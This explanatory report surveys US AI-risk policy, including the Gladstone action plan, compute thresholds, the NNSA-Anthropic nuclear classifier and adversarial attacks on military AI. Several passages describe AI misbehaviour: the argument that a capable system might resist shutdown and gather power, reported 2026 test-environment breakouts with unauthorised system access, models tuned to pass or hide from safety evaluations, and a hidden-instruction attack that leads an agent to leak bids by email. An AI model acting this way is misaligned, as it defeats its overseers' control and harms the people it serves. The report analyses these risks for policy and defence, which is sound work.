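Harris and colleagues argue that attackers could turn advanced AI into a weapon, that AI could escape its developers' control, and that competition between laboratories makes both more likely.

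The weapons described in the action plan were cyberattacks, mass disinformation, biological agents and swarms of robots. In 2024 the evidence was mostly a trend towards such attacks. VentureBeat notes that no AI system could yet carry one out in full, but people were already misusing AI to make fake images and automated phone calls, and models kept improving. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quotes a related Gladstone document, which describes a scenario where someone crashes the North American electricity grid with a one-line command. Nobody has publicly reported anything close to that, though the Claude Code hacking campaign of 2025 suggests that the trend was real.

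The case for loss of control is more theoretical. A system cannot achieve its goal once someone switches it off, and money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist being switched off and gather power, even if nobody told it to. This could happen only if developers build a system with very broad abilities whose goals differ from the ones they intended.

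Harris and colleagues, quoted in Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), admit that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that such a system would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. They add that experiments on weaker models have "significant limitations" as a guide. HSOAC's analysts had no better data but were much less worried. The two teams differed mainly over the burden of proof. Gladstone's team wanted developers to show that a system was safe, while HSOAC's wanted a plausible account of how it would cause a catastrophe.

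In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The incidents, which happened during tests of hacking ability, show that containment can fail at leading laboratories, as one of Gladstone's unnamed sources had feared two years earlier, though they fall well short of a system that nobody can stop.

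The claim about competition has better support from public facts. The laboratories had said openly that they aimed to build artificial general intelligence, and they were raising billions of dollars to do it. The first company to succeed may take most of the profit, so each has a stronger reason to hurry than to spend on safety.

Gladstone added testimony from inside the laboratories, almost all of it anonymous. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that one person thought their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Technical staff privately judged that security at many laboratories could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft. A source with direct knowledge of one laboratory said it was adjusting its models to pass safety evaluations.

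Readers cannot tell how common these views were. Jeremie Harris called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers worried about their employers, which suggests that worried people were more likely to talk to it. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's concerns, pointed out that a few alarming quotations from about 200 conversations would not persuade a sceptic. He asked what percentage of those interviewed thought their laboratory was unprepared.

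The numerical estimates are even weaker. Gladstone asked specialists at the laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. Harris later said the team had asked only five to ten people. No such incident is known to have happened that year, but this barely tests the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80 per cent chance that there would be none.

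Some insiders have since spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Signatures from that many employees are better evidence of concern than a handful of anonymous remarks, though they don't show how great the danger is.

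### Five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort. Each is meant to gain time for the ones after it.

Under the plan, the executive branch would start with interim safeguards lasting one to three years. An AI Observatory would monitor developments at the leading laboratories, and a task force from several agencies would enforce temporary rules on developers. The government would also tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. If it lacked the legal power to impose the rules, it would ask companies to follow them voluntarily.

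Next, the government would build its capacity by setting up interagency working groups, training officials, agreeing on warning signs of an AI emergency and writing contingency plans for specific scenarios. This is probably the least controversial part of the plan. It is also the part closest to Gladstone's business, since the company sells AI training to government.

In the third part of the plan, the federal government would fund research on making advanced AI safe and controllable, and would develop safety and security standards. Harris and colleagues warn regulators not to rely too heavily on evaluations, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model to hide dangerous behaviour, which is easier than removing it.

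Congress would then replace the interim rules with permanent law, which the plan estimated would take at least four years. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license the development and release of advanced models. Developers could face civil and criminal liability, and the government would have emergency powers to suspend a licence or halt dangerous work. According to Mowshowitz, companies could sue for their losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified.

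Finally, the United States would seek a treaty with the same safeguards, an International AI Agency to verify that countries complied, and joint controls on the supply of chips. The authors put this step last because they wanted working rules at home before asking other countries to adopt them, although the diplomacy would begin early.

### How a computing threshold works

The licensing system depends on how much calculation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

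A developer can work out the total before training begins. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice gets 40 per cent of that speed. (The company is invented.)

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

At this rate the company reaches 10²³ operations in about seven hours, 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in 29 days. These three totals are the thresholds in Gladstone's worked example, as Mowshowitz reports it. The table compares them with thresholds that governments have set. The figure for the American export rule comes from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

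| Operations used in training | Source of the line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Gladstone's example | The developer must check how the model scores on a test of general knowledge |
| 10²⁴ | Gladstone's example | Strict controls apply, including protection of the model's weights |
| 10²⁵ | Gladstone's example | Nobody may train the model for now |
| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI Act | Regulators scrutinise the model |
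| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | The developer must report to the government |
| 10²⁶ | US export rule of January 2025, withdrawn that May | Controls apply to exports of the model's weights |

Regulators favour computing power as a measure for practical reasons. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that computing is essential to training, that officials can quantify it and verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Computing also depends on physical chips, which governments can control. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the United Nations (2025).

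Gladstone set its thresholds by working backwards from a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. In the example, the regulator aims for 18 months to match GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. Mowshowitz cites an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone with 1,100 of the chips above would need about 18 months to perform that many, so the regulator would have to stop unlicensed groups from assembling a larger cluster.

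Thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the 18 months in the same calculation become nine, without anyone breaking a rule or buying another chip. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that laboratories have already trained sophisticated models with less computing than earlier ones needed. A reader of Mowshowitz's review observed that a legal limit might even speed this up, because it would reward developers for getting more out of each operation.

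Harris and colleagues recognise that improving methods could eventually make it impractical to contain AI by limiting computing. In their example, a model that scores 70 per cent on the knowledge test moves into the stricter class however little computing it used. They also suggest that the regulator consider blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but concede that this could harm American companies and might not be feasible.

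### Objections and the authors' replies

Mowshowitz thought the structure sensible but the thresholds much too low. On the estimate above, GPT-4 had already passed the highest one, so the example would have outlawed a kind of model that companies were selling. Mowshowitz would have forbidden nothing below 10²⁷. Gladstone's side replied under the review that all the figures were illustrations and that the regulator would set the real ones, because any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

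Nearly every leading model of 2026 would probably be above 10²⁵. Companies have sold such models for years without the extinction-level disaster that Gladstone feared, which counts against a threshold that low. In 2024, Edouard Harris answered this kind of argument by comparing the situation to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is little evidence that the next will be safe. The comparison works only if the next model is dangerous in a way that earlier ones were not, and that is disputed.

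The plan's proposal on open models also drew strong objections. Harris and colleagues wanted the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sympathised with the concern but asked TIME whether developers would move to Europe. Edouard Harris said the team had looked hard for alternatives. It settled on a ban because users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall it.

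The government did not accept that case. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it wanted to keep the option open. Allen's question has since become harder to answer. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. An American ban would now do little to keep such models from attackers unless China joined it, and Mowshowitz found no explanation in the plan of why China would.

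Other critics thought the whole subject was a distraction. Krietzberg complained that the report ignored harm AI was already doing. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told him that there was "a lot of hype" but also real threats. Bader doubted that artificial general intelligence was near, but liked the report's five lines of effort and its attention to supply chains. Harris and colleagues reply that governments can deal with present and future harms together, and Mowshowitz agrees.

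Beall left Gladstone on the day the plan came out to launch a political action committee for AI safety, and the Harris brothers have gone on to lobby for the plan's proposals. In June 2024 Gladstone published a guide urging Congress to adopt licensing, liability and protection for whistleblowers. The brothers say they began as start-up founders sceptical of regulation and changed their minds after talking to laboratory staff. They also cite their independence from large technology companies as a reason to trust them, but they still have an interest in whether the proposals are adopted, which readers can see from their lobbying.

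The plan's first page carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the government. An official repeated this to Egan while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. Such disclaimers are routine, but this one mattered more than most because headlines called the plan "government-commissioned", and readers could easily have mistaken it for government policy.

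### The proposals and the rules of late 2026

Allen said in 2024 that the United States was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold, and so far it has not. The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president made clear at the September 2026 launch of its accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary commitments, Gladstone's fallback, have become the main federal approach.

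The research proposals fared better. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability (how models work internally), evaluations and biosecurity among the administration's priorities. It also supports open-source AI and removing regulations, so it accepts the part of Gladstone's programme that costs companies least.

State laws go further than federal law but do not require licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which both place duties on developers of large models. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California protects whistleblowers, as Gladstone had urged Congress to do. Neither law covers companies that supply computing power, whereas Gladstone wanted licences for chip suppliers and data centres as well as developers.

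By 2026 the laboratories were proposing their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would test AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. This is the industry proposal closest to the regulator Gladstone proposed. The institute found that OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, was most detailed about overriding state laws and much vaguer about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Gladstone tried to answer those last three questions in its worked example.

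Governments have not created an International AI Agency, but employees revived the idea behind it when they asked the US government, in their July 2026 letter, to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This is more modest than a treaty, but it starts with China, whose absence would have undermined Gladstone's plan.

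The Harris brothers have moved on to the question of how the United States might run a national project to build superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has chapters on spies, data centres, chip supply and the chain of command. The State Department has since reorganised its security bureaus, including the one that commissioned the original plan. DiNanno (2026), the official in charge of them, described the changes to the Senate. The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors, and it does not appear to have announced a decision since.

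## Nuclear weapons questions and the national laboratories

Gladstone's team wanted AI developers to show that their models were safe. No company can do that alone for nuclear weapons, because the knowledge needed to check a model's answers is secret. If a model gives a fluent, detailed reply to a tester's question about weapon design, the company's staff cannot tell whether it is correct or just textbook physics mixed with invented details. A weapons scientist could tell, but would break the law by explaining it to them.

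The results are just as sensitive. Publishing a list of the questions a model answered correctly would confirm those answers for every reader. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also treats information about designing and making nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. A model could therefore disclose restricted data that nobody had given it, by combining information from public sources.

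In biology, where much of the research is public, companies can hire specialists and do a good deal of testing themselves. OpenAI tried something similar for nuclear and radiological weapons in 2024. It asked nine specialists with experience in industry and government to question an unreleased version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such specialists can recognise an alarming answer, but anyone who learned the relevant secrets in government is not allowed to tell the company exactly why it is alarming.

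### The nuclear agency and its laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear arsenal and tries to keep nuclear materials away from terrorists and other states. It relies heavily on the department's 17 national laboratories. All but one are federally funded research centres, the same legal type as HSOAC but with their own experimental facilities. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the NNSA and work on the weapons themselves. They already had scientists with security clearances and computers approved for secret data, so the government did not need a new body to test AI.

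NSM-25, the October 2024 White House memorandum that President Trump has since replaced, gave NNSA 120 days to start building a testing system. The system was to run classified and unclassified tests, using automated questions and human red teams. NNSA also had to find legal and technical ways to bring in models quickly, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers would test each model as its developer had built it and, where appropriate, after further training to bring out more of its abilities. Testing after further training matters because an attacker who downloads a model can retrain it too.

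The laboratories are also customers of the AI companies. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. According to OpenAI, researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share the machine. Weapons scientists can therefore see directly what a model can do with classified work, but the agency responsible for judging the models also depends on their makers for its research tools.

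In June 2026 NNSA opened a cloud system for secret and restricted data, which it set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). NNSA described it as a milestone in modernising its computing. Such a system could also make testing models easier, since testers need to run a model where they can compare its answers with secret documents.

### From testing Claude to filtering its conversations

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before the presidential memorandum required such tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories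 and other organisations that could do their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began to build a safeguard. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It is a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and it separates potentially harmful conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

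A filter is possible without sharing secrets because it only has to recognise a dangerous question, not know the answer. A bank clerk can tell that a caller is asking for the code to the vault without knowing the code. Anthropic describes roughly these steps:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development. They kept the list at a level of classification that allowed them to give it to the company.
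2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Working from example prompts supplied by NNSA, the company generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

With artificial prompts, NNSA did not have to reveal classified information and Anthropic did not have to hand over its customers' conversations. The company thought the gap between a secretive agency and a private firm was harder to bridge than the technical problems.

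The classifier and its test came from the same partnership and drew on the same expertise, so a good score mainly shows that the classifier learned what NNSA's staff were able to share. Signs too sensitive for the list may be missing from both the classifier and the test. A real weapons programme might phrase its questions in ways that nobody thought to include.

### What the test results show

According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

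These figures make it possible to work out roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. All the errors, 3.8 per cent of the total, were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, so their share of the test was:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

Of 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.963⁸⁰) of flagging none of the 80. The absence of false alarms in this test is therefore consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to almost 4 per cent.

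That range matters because harmful questions are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company screens 2 million conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 are harmful. At Anthropic's detection rate, the classifier would catch 19 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at three possible false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful share of all flags |
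|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 per cent | About 74,000 | 19 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 2,000 | 19 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001 per cent | About 20 | 19 | About half |

If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, more than 99 per cent of the conversations the classifier flags will be harmless, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Overall accuracy does not reveal it, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

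A second check can make the number of flags manageable. If a slower, more careful system reviewed each flag in the middle row, clearing 99 per cent of the harmless conversations and keeping 95 per cent of the harmful ones, about 20 harmless and 18 harmful conversations would remain, few enough for a person to read. Anthropic uses two stages in another of its safety systems, starting with a filter that needs little computing power. This first filter can raise more false alarms because its flags go to a more accurate filter instead of triggering an immediate refusal. The figures above are optimistic, though, because they assume that the second check does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

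### The filter in use

Anthropic first ran the classifier on a share of Claude's conversations as an experiment. The classifier had produced no false alarms in the test, but it soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news, when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second process, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless.

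This is a good argument for a second check. It also shows that the base rate changes from week to week. A nuclear crisis prompts many harmless questions, so reviewers have the most false alarms to clear when a real attempt may be most worrying.

Anthropic's example of a correct detection came from its own red team. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that team members had sent as a routine exercise, without knowing it was running. This is somewhat better evidence than the artificial test because the testers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind, but they were still Anthropic employees imitating an attacker. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real use, and could hardly have calculated one, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

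### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She called the company's promise that Claude would not help build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

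She is right that the public evidence doesn't show a need for it. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published what the red team found, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude knew anything dangerous. But a model might be able to work out a secret it has never seen. The White House noted in NSM-25 that AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. NNSA is equipped to assess whether they could do the same with scattered publications on nuclear physics, though it may never be able to give its answer in public.

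The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes workshops that the Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The specialists there thought an attacker's main obstacle was a lack of high-quality nuclear material rather than a lack of knowledge. They worried most about theft of this material and about sabotage that causes a large release of radiation from a nuclear facility.

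AI might help with either by assembling public information about a site, refining a plan of attack or deceiving staff. The Forum stresses that these ideas are preliminary. Such uses would make existing threats worse, and HSOAC's analysts similarly described AI as an amplifier. They also differ from the questions that Anthropic and NNSA designed their classifier to catch, because someone collecting public facts about a power station may never ask how a weapon works.

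The Forum therefore suggests that testing the defences of nuclear facilities may be more useful than concentrating on the information AI models contain. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, because it leaves more of the work to the nuclear industry. The argument is still convincing when the threat comes from terrorists, who have no nuclear material. It is less convincing for a government that already has some, although such a government probably also has its own scientists.

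### Wider use and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Forum so that other companies could copy it, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily do so. Five months later, in January 2026, the Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard but named no other company that had adopted Anthropic's. It asked for shared tests that need no classified information, which would suit its members better. Such tests could cover the security of facilities and materials but could not establish whether a model's answer about weapon design was correct.

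There is also no public chemical or biological version of the partnership, although Anthropic thought the approach would work for other threats. Under NSM-25, the Energy Department had to help plan secret tests of models for chemical and biological dangers by May 2025 and set up a pilot project by July. The plan had to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, which is a real concern when government scientists ask a model how to make a disease worse. There is no public sign that the department finished either task before the President replaced the memorandum. The department does belong to an interagency taskforce on AI testing, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024.

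A largely unrelated dispute then affected the nuclear partnership. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to give the armed forces unrestricted use of Claude. It wanted assurances that they would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

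Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had been ordered to phase these out within six months. A few days after the order, Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without endangering their government work.

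In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in Washington. Officials also disagreed in public. The commerce secretary said on 2 September that the administration trusted Anthropic, and a senior Pentagon official replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

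Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said what happened to the nuclear tests. The order concerned agencies' use of Claude. Testing a model for dangers is arguably different, but it still requires access to the model and probably an agreement with the company. Stopping the tests would be a mistake even if every accusation against Anthropic were true, because the public would keep using Claude and the government would know less about what Claude could tell them. Anthropic can keep running the classifier by itself, but without NNSA's staff it would have nobody to update the list of warning signs as models and attackers change.

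In a statement on the White House's Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department and said it hoped to expand their work together.

### Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest

A filter is itself an AI system that an attacker can try to deceive. Two other Energy Department laboratories study this kind of problem, which is counter-AI in the second sense, and have worked on it with DHS.

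Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee hosts the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), which studies attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses they exploit. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes two of its tools. Researchers use Lantern to examine attacks interactively and understand what real cyberattacks might do to critical infrastructure. Photon, which the centre was preparing to release, is meant to evaluate large numbers of models, including those in software that protects infrastructure automatically. The centre works with DHS, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to spread these methods through the government.

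Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said that a security assessment takes people many months, while an agency may need to put a model into service within a month. Running the tests on a supercomputer could close that gap. Begoli also said that researchers do not yet understand all the weaknesses of AI models. A supercomputer can quickly try thousands of known attacks, but this cannot rule out weaknesses that nobody has discovered. The public description of Lantern and Photon covers their purpose but gives no results, so it is hard to say how well they work.

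Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State shared its research with DHS at two meetings in June 2023, before President Biden asked the department to report on AI and weapons. The lab's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023) describes both meetings. The first was a two-day summit at which several national laboratories presented their research to parts of DHS, including the Transportation Security Administration. Most of Pacific Northwest's talks were about subjects other than hostile AI, including ways to detect chemical and biological threats and a test meant to predict how dangerous a respiratory germ is without first identifying it.

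One talk did concern attacks on AI. Nell Byler presented GUMBY, a project on models that combine several kinds of image, such as pictures taken at different wavelengths. It measures how well these models perform when an image is corrupted, whether by accident or on purpose. An attacker who can alter one kind of image may not fool a model that also uses another, but this depends on how the model combines them, so the researchers compared different methods.

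The second meeting, a week later, was entirely about "adversarial AI threats". DHS's Science and Technology Directorate organised it with Oak Ridge and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, another of the department's federally funded research centres. More than 80 experts attended, some from Japan and the European Union. Ryan Eddy, who directed Pacific Northwest's homeland security work, called the two meetings "a helpful first step".

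They probably helped DHS learn which laboratory to ask about each topic. PNNL's account lists the talks and participants but not the workshop's conclusions, and it mentions no agreed plan or later assessment.

### Open models and unpublished results

Anthropic can screen conversations with Claude because they pass through its computers. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company is in a position to screen the conversations, and, as Gladstone's team pointed out, the user can cheaply remove any refusals the developer built in. Someone Claude has refused to help can therefore find a capable substitute.

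NNSA can test an open model, as NSM-25 intended, but people around the world may have copies by the time it finds a problem. It would be better to leave dangerous documents out of the training data, which the Forum considers promising but unproven. This is harder for nuclear information because the government would have to tell developers what to leave out without revealing which subjects are most sensitive. A list of warning signs like the one NNSA gave Anthropic might also help with this, but it would not affect developers in countries that do not cooperate with NNSA.

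Outsiders also cannot check most of the results. NNSA confirmed that the classifier's labels were correct, but the published figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if its product looks safe. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. Nobody should publish the list of warning signs, which would show a careful attacker what to avoid, or the answers that worried the red team.

Publishing other facts would reveal little sensitive information. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the classifier flags in a month and what share turn out to be harmless. NNSA could say how many models it has tested and whether it asked for changes to any of them. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and scientists with security clearances, could repeat some of the tests and announce only whether it reached the same conclusions.

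## Attacks on the military's own AI systems

Military researchers were studying attacks on AI systems, the second sense of counter-AI, several years before the government asked its weapons offices about language models. The armed forces had begun to use AI to search pictures, radar images and intercepted messages, and an enemy who could fool the software might hide from it. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, who oversaw intelligence and cyber policy for the Air Force, warned that if an adversary could introduce uncertainty at any point, the service would be "kind of dead in the water", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

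### The Adversarial AI Working Group

*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes an Adversarial AI Working Group for people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The paper mentions "founding members" but doesn't list them, so the best guide to who took part is where its seven authors worked: two Army research centres, the cyber institute at West Point, an NSA laboratory and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

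The group wanted to avoid duplicated research, tell its members about existing projects and find results that were ready for use. Its plan covered how protection against deception overlaps with making AI reliable and explainable, how to defend a whole system from data collection to daily use, and how weaknesses differ depending on how a model learns.

The plan to protect whole systems has held up best. Shipp and colleagues noted that most researchers were protecting only the model, and that defences which worked for pictures and spam often failed on computer networks. Nobody had properly worked out how to test a model's security or which defence suited which risk. Four years later, GAO found a similar disconnect between risks and precautions in the infrastructure assessments. Oak Ridge's tools now address the gap in security testing.

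It is unclear what became of the group. At about the time of the paper, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was introducing 32 AI products across the department. Its chief technology officer told FedScoop, in *Pentagon actively working to combat adversarial AI*, that it was exploring ways to share data and models for protection, but he did not say a strategy was coming. The NSA centre that opened in 2023 has since taken on much of the same work.

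### How the attacks work

The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes security for AI as keeping a system from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoned training data makes a system learn the wrong thing, altered inputs make it do the wrong thing, and theft makes it reveal the wrong thing. Hidden instructions can make a language model do or reveal the wrong thing.

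*Altered inputs.* An attacker changes what the system sees so that it gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice because a model combines weak evidence from many places. Suppose a simple program adds up evidence from 10,000 dots in a picture and reports a truck if the total is above zero. One picture scores 30. If an attacker shifts each dot's contribution by only 0.004 in the wrong direction, the score becomes:

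30 − (10,000 × 0.004) = −10

The program no longer reports a truck, though no single dot looks different. Real models do more than add, but small changes can build up in them in a similar way. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which way to shift each dot. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute, calculate the changes on that, and hope they also work on the original.

An attacker can poison a model's training data by tampering with the examples from which it learns. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an experiment in which a poisoned model recognised ordinary stop signs but mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Such a fault is hard to find in testing because the model behaves normally when the square is absent.

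Systems that keep learning can also be attacked more slowly. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal The Next Wave, includes a fictional story in which foreign hackers obtain a copy of the AI that guards a military base's network. They send the base slightly odd but harmless traffic, which the AI gradually learns to accept as normal, until it would also accept an attack. The NSA learns of the plan, reproduces it and helps the manufacturer correct the retraining process in time. The story illustrates the attack well but makes the defence look better than it should, since the defence depends on spies identifying the product before the hackers finish.

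An attacker can steal a model by copying its files, or imitate it by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Attackers may also be able to recover training data from a model, as researchers did when they reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. For an intelligence agency, the training data may be more secret than the model.

Attackers can hide instructions in the documents a language model reads. The model receives these documents and its user's request as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Suppose a supply officer asks an AI agent to summarise bids from contractors, and one bid contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to forward the other bids to an outside address. If the agent can send email, it may do so.

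Every defence has a cost or a gap:

| Attack | Matching defence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Train the model on altered examples; compare several sensors | Attackers can devise alterations that the training did not include |
| Poisoned training data | Record where data came from; compare the model with an older, trusted version | Nobody can check every item in a very large collection |
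| Theft of a model | Guard the files; limit how often outsiders can question the model | Useless once a copy is out |
| Hidden instructions | Restrict what an agent can reach; have a person approve risky actions | The agent saves less work |

### RAND's tests of hiding from AI

Between 2013 and 2020, academic researchers published thousands of papers, many of them alarming, on attacks that alter an AI system's inputs. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an enemy could use such attacks in the field. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the study at another of RAND's federally funded research centres, the National Defense Research Institute. The team finished in August 2021, and RAND published the results sixteen months later, after a security review.

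In the study's scenario, American forces use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy object. People can examine only a little of the material, so AI searches it and people check what it finds. The enemy wants the AI to miss the object. The sponsor advised on the choice of sensors, and its preferences were one reason Zhang and colleagues left out decoys, which would overwhelm the human checkers with false alarms. The team also left out attacks through a computer network.

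The team first measured how much an attacker needs to know. The accuracy of a small program that sorted pictures fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker had an exact copy of it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The team recommends keeping such details secret, which makes an attacker work harder, but in this test secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Keeping spare models in reserve, in case an enemy stole the one in use, did not help. The team had to divide the training data among three models, and each was weaker against the attack than a single model trained on all of it.

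The attacker in that test could change every pixel of a tiny digital image. For a more realistic test, the team printed patterned patches to confuse three detection programs, whose workings they knew completely. They then drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it. On a computer, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet, because its camera could no longer capture the pattern. At the distances from which military aircraft watch, a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would be too big for a moving vehicle.

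Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would fail. At 30 frames a second, the software would spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

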